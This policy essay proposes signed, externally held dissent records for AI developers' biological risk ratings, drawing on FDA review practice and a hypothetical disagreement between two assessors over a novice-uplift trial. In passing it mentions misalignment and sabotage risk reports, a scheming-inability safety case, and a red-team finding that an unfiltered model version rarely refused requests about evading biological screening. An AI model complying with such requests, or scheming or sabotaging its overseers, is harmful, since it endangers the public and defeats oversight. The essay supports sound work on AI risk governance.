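No AI developer seems to have published a dissent by one of its own assessors over a biological risk rating. A long system card could contain one that is easy to miss, but system cards don't normally include dissents.

The closest AI equivalent of an FDA discipline review concerns misalignment rather than biology. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the misalignment risk from Anthropic's deployed models as very low but not negligible. Anthropic published two reviews with the report: an internal one signed by two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an independent one by METR. A signed internal review would be just as feasible for biology, with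 redactions where a detail might help an attacker.

The August 2026 report also revealed an internal dispute about misalignment. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision to raise the risk rating from "very low" to "low" had been "genuinely contested inside the company," with senior people on both sides. It also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports." Anthropic published these comments and called the criticisms fair.

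Outsiders can learn from this that a dispute took place, but not who was on each side or what their best arguments were. Anthropic wrote that its own arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty, so some of the objectors may have thought the new rating too cautious. A short signed statement from each side would have shown whether they did. The public doesn't even know whether anyone at the company disputed the biological ratings, so it can't distinguish a "low" that every biologist there supported from one that half of them opposed.

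## A dissent record for AI biological risk assessments

Before a developer rates an AI model's biological risk, each assessor could sign a one-page judgment. The developer would have to keep the page unaltered, give written reasons if it rejects the judgment, and send a copy to someone outside the company for later release. Parts of this design come from published proposals, and the rest is inferred from what has worked and failed at the FDA. No developer seems to have tried the full design.

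### What others have proposed

The closest existing proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmark tests. One criterion covers notable disagreements over what the results mean. For full credit, a developer must summarize any such disagreement, leaving out sensitive details, and explain how it was handled. If there were none, the developer must say so and describe how it would have handled one.

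In their invented sample text, three of eight safety staff object to a risk rating. Three outside experts study the dispute for three days and back the rating 2–1. The chief executive and the head of safety keep the rating but order earlier retesting, and the company sends both sides' positions to the UK and US government institutes.

This would be a big improvement on current practice. But the standard doesn't require assessors to write anything down before the report, so readers can't check a developer's statement that nobody disagreed.

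*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would control their own reports, which could include unresolved disagreements, and the company could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information. The paper is mainly about how companies use AI internally, but the same terms would suit assessments of biological risk.

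*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It proposes a dissent channel that must resolve disputes as well as report them, with a surrogate to speak for any dissenter who wants to stay anonymous.

### Six parts and the FDA experience behind them

| Part | How it would work | FDA feature or failure behind it | Closest AI proposal |
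|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments | Each assessor signs a page before the team discusses the rating | Separate discipline reviews require a recommendation; in an integrated review, silence looks like agreement | None of the three |
| No alterations | Assessors can add dated notes but can't change a final judgment | The law protects final reviews but not drafts | None of the three |
| Reasons for overruling | The decision-maker answers the dissenter's main argument | Summary reviews must explain disagreements; only Woodcock, Unger's opponent, had reviewed his scientific case | McCaslin and colleagues; Hastings-Woodhouse |
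| Outside copy | A government institute or nonprofit gets the file immediately | The FDA keeps the file, out of the sponsor's reach | McCaslin and colleagues, in their sample text |
| Release trigger | The model's public release, or one year after the rating if there is no release | Approval starts a 30-day clock, but reviews of refused drugs usually stay secret | Charnock and colleagues, who want reports at least quarterly |
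| Independent redaction | Someone who didn't make the decision removes hazardous details | Disclosure staff redact the memos, but have reasons to remove too much | Charnock and colleagues |

A copy of the dissent record held outside the company matters more for AI than it would for drugs, because a developer's biologist works for the company that wants to release the model, rather than for the government as an FDA reviewer does. That company also keeps the records.

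Each judgment should give a rating, the assessor's confidence in it, the main reason, and the evidence that would change the assessor's mind. It should also include a forecast that someone can check later. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. None concretely stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

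Reed and colleagues also used a similar procedure. For most of the tests, two analysts separately graded the reporting and wrote down their reasons, then all three authors met to settle the differences, voting in a few cases. So even a very small team can record its judgments before discussing them.

The procedure has to be quick. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. Each assessor could write a page on that schedule, but an appeal as slow as the FDA's would end long after the release.

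### A trial that supports two ratings

A real trial shows how two competent assessors could disagree. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

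Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many finished the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only | Comparison |
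|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% CI 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Risk ratio 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Progress through the tasks | Ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Ahead at one | Statistical model favors AI on every task (81% to 96% probability) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the data | | | Risk ratio 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

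Hong and colleagues conclude that the models gave a modest benefit but did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures. They chose the method behind the 1.42 estimate after the trial because so few people had finished the tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports no significant advantage on the main measure but a "positive trend."

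Results from computer-based tests look more worrying. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. But only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests, and nobody had to handle cells.

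### Two judgments and an overruling

Suppose that in March 2026 a developer is assessing whether a new model could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon. Adams and Baker, two hypothetical biologists on its staff, have read the trial and some unpublished tests in which the new model did better than the models in the trial.

Adams is 80% confident that the model has not crossed the threshold. Only nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks, and AI didn't help them do it. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Adams would reconsider if a new trial showed that AI doubled the success rate.

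Baker is 65% confident that the model has crossed the threshold. Even if AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The AI group did better on the cell task, where many people succeeded, and finished it about six days sooner. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyze. A determined attacker could use a better model and practice for much longer than eight weeks.

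Adams and Baker also estimate the chance that at least 15% of the AI group would finish the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with the new model. Adams says 10% and Baker says 60%.

Baker is right that such a small trial can't rule out a large benefit, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it to estimate the worst case. But Baker's rating also depends on a guess about how much the newer model would help in a laboratory, and the trial can't settle that.

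Clark, the head of safety, sides with Adams. In the memo, Clark accepts Baker's objection that the trial could have missed a significant difference, and so can't rely only on the trial having found none. Clark argues instead that "significantly help" means more than a 1.4-fold improvement, and that the unpublished tests don't show the new model reaching that level. Clark also keeps the stronger safety filters on and orders another trial, much as the FDA attaches conditions to disputed approvals.

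The next trial would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%. This may be too expensive, so Clark asks for a smaller trial that measures progress through each step. Clark also states in advance what result would reverse the decision.

### Who sees what

The record would have three versions. A cleared reviewer here means an outside expert with permission to read sensitive material.

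| | Regulator | Cleared reviewer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | The day of the decision | Before the model's release | Conclusions within 30 days of release; full reasoning six months after release, where safe |
| Adams's and Baker's judgments | Full text with names | Full text with job titles | Ratings, forecasts and arguments about the published trial |
| Unpublished tests | Full results | Full results, read at the developer's office | That they exist and which rating they support |
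| Clark's memo | Full text | Full text | Clark's name, decision and reasons, without hazardous details |

The first public version might read:

> Two biologists assessed this model. One concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. The other concluded that it probably had, because the published trial was too small to rule out a large benefit and the model did better than its predecessors in unpublished tests. The head of safety chose the lower rating and ordered another trial. An outside redactor removed two paragraphs about the unpublished tests. Those paragraphs are important to the second biologist's conclusion.

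The last sentence applies Charnock and colleagues' rule that evaluators should state whether redactions are material to their conclusions. A reader who can't see the tests at least learns that the published trial is only part of Baker's case.

### What the record would be good for

Outsiders could check some of the reasoning. Any statistician could confirm Baker's point about the trial's size without learning anything hazardous. Outsiders couldn't check the claims about the unpublished tests, so a cleared reviewer needs to see the results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly argues that a developer could understate the risks of its internal AI use if nobody outside can check its reports.

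The forecasts would show over time whose judgment is reliable. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. If at least 15% of the AI group succeeded in a new trial, Adams would score 0.81 and Baker 0.16. If fewer did, Adams would score 0.01 and Baker 0.36. One question proves very little, but 20 or 30 could reveal an assessor who is always too worried or too relaxed.

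The Active Site trial has already been a test of this kind. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The median was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The differences between these groups could be due to chance, but nearly everyone's forecast was too high, which we know only because the forecasts were recorded before the results.

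Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A company that published only "very low" would hide this disagreement. After the forecasters saw the trial's result and each other's answers, the range narrowed considerably. The forecasters may have learned something, or some may have deferred to the group. A team that records only its final view can't tell which happened.

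Catastrophes are too rare for forecasts about them to be scored usefully. Forecast questions should be about results due within a year or two, such as trial outcomes, benchmark scores, or whether testers get past the filters.

A record would also make it harder to overrule someone quietly. Clark could still reject Baker's view for a bad reason, as officials can at the FDA, but would have to sign the reason and send it outside the company.

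### Dissent can point to a dangerous capability

An assessor who argues that a model's risk rating is too low may describe a dangerous task the model does well. An attacker who reads the published dissent might learn which model to use and what to ask. This is the most serious objection to publishing dissents, and it rules out publishing every one in full.

But much disagreement is about how to interpret evidence that is already public, or about statistics, thresholds and testing methods. Hong and colleagues published their trial in detail after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks and authorized it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving dangerous details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from it.

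Developers can sometimes fix a problem before a finding is published. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. By the time SecureBio published this finding on 2 December, it was of little use to an attacker, but it still showed the public that testing had caught a weakness.

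Delaying publication helps less with models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix copies that other people already have. It also doesn't help if the dissent describes a method that would work without the model. The redactor should consider a paragraph's content as well as its age when deciding what to withhold, and some paragraphs may have to stay secret indefinitely.

Even disclosing that a biologist objected could draw attention to a model, though this matters less when the developer has already published the model's benchmark scores. If the objection is that the model is far more dangerous than its rating suggests, the regulator should see the objection immediately, but the public version should wait until the developer has fixed or withdrawn the model.

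### Small teams and identifiable authors

If a company has only three biologists, removing a dissenter's name won't hide their identity from colleagues, and people who know the field may guess it too. Publication could also make assessors more cautious, and evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests that delaying it wouldn't be enough to reassure them.

The surrogate that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help in a large organization, but in a team of three, the manager could probably tell whose argument it was no matter who presented it. Companies could add outside assessors to the group, or they could combine several models in one annual count, though readers of that count wouldn't know which model was in dispute.

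Legal protection from retaliation is more useful than anonymity here. The outside copy would also help, because a biologist punished by their manager could prove what they had written and when. Assessors should be able to choose whether the public version names them.

### Lawsuits

Companies have good reason to fear these records. If someone used the model in an attack, lawyers for the victims would quote Baker's judgment. Charnock and colleagues warn that sharing internal documents with evaluators could expose the documents to compelled disclosure. They suggest that the evaluator agree in advance to notify the developer of a legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. This would protect confidential details about the model, but the memo could still be used against the company.

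Clark's memo could help the company by showing that it took the objection seriously and acted on part of it. An unanswered email from Baker would look worse in court.

The legal risk could still stop developers from keeping dissent records voluntarily. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the related worry that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety arguments. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by providing that an internal dissent can't prove negligence on its own, while letting courts consider the facts it describes. They could also require every large developer to keep these records, so that careful companies wouldn't be the only ones taking the risk.

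### No approval date, and models that are soon replaced

The FDA's deadline for publishing its review documents starts when it approves a drug. Nobody has to approve an AI model, so a deadline for publishing its risk assessment can start at public release instead. SecureBio published its summary 15 days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, sooner than the FDA has to post most of an approval package.

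The one-year limit is meant to cover models that a company uses only internally or holds back because the assessors were worried, since these have no release date. Without it, the record would have the same gap that the FDA's system has for refused drugs. For internal models, developers could also use the confidential quarterly reports they must file under California and New York law. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests publishing redacted versions of these reports.

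Drugs can stay on the market for decades, but a newer model may replace an AI system within months. A dissent published a year later might describe a model that nobody uses, so the public should get the conclusions within 30 days. The full text would still be useful later because the company will probably use similar tests and thresholds for its next model. If Baker was right about the trial's size, the problem will affect every rating that relies on that trial.

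### Staged and trivial dissent

A company could ask someone to write a weak objection so that the process looks open. Assessors could also fill their judgments with minor reservations to protect themselves if something went wrong.

Requiring a judgment from everyone makes dissent harder to stage, because the company can't pick one compliant dissenter and keep the others silent. Someone who invents an objection also has to attach a forecast to it, and will look foolish if their forecasts keep turning out wrong. The count could include only disagreements that would change the rating, the safeguards or the decision to release, which would keep out trivial complaints.

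A dissent record wouldn't stop a company from hiring only assessors who agree with it. To check for this, the record's outside holder could give the same evidence to a few independent biologists each year and compare their ratings with those of the company's staff. If the outsiders often disagreed and the staff never did, the company would need to explain the difference.

### Choosing what to release

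| Option | Errors it could expose | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only | False claims of consensus; a team that never disagrees | Bad arguments on either side |
| Conclusions without evidence | A summary that misdescribes the objection; a decision that doesn't answer it | Mistakes in the data or calculations |
| Delayed text | Faulty statistics, weak reasoning, poor forecasters | Problems that someone had to fix before release |
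| Confidential access | Missing or misreported evidence, early enough to act | Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the developer or doesn't report |

Counts take the least work to publish and reveal the least to an attacker. Suppose a developer reported no disagreements in ten assessments. If disagreements actually occurred in 24% of its assessments, the share of FDA packages in which MacGregor and colleagues found one, ten assessments without any would happen only about 6% of the time. The report would be a good reason for a regulator to ask for the signed judgments. It wouldn't prove that anyone was hiding dissent, because AI teams may disagree less often than FDA staff and assessments of similar models aren't independent.

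Publishing conclusions is much more informative, as long as they describe the dissenter's expertise, which the CIA's public paper on Iraq left out. For example, "the assessor who ran the laboratory trial thinks it was too small" is much more useful than "one assessor disagreed."

Confidential access is the only option in the table that could catch false evidence before a release, but the public would have to trust the reviewer. Charnock and colleagues warn that announcing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security, and they recommend detailed public reports. Their case for detail is strong, though reports on biology will need more redactions than those on most subjects.

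The options work best together. A regulator and a cleared reviewer could see everything before release. The public could get the counts and conclusions within 30 days and the safe parts of the text later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how to disclose or act on the results of outside evaluations, so the first version of the record will probably need changes. A developer could start with one model, collect the signed judgments, deposit them with an outside institute, and publish only the count.
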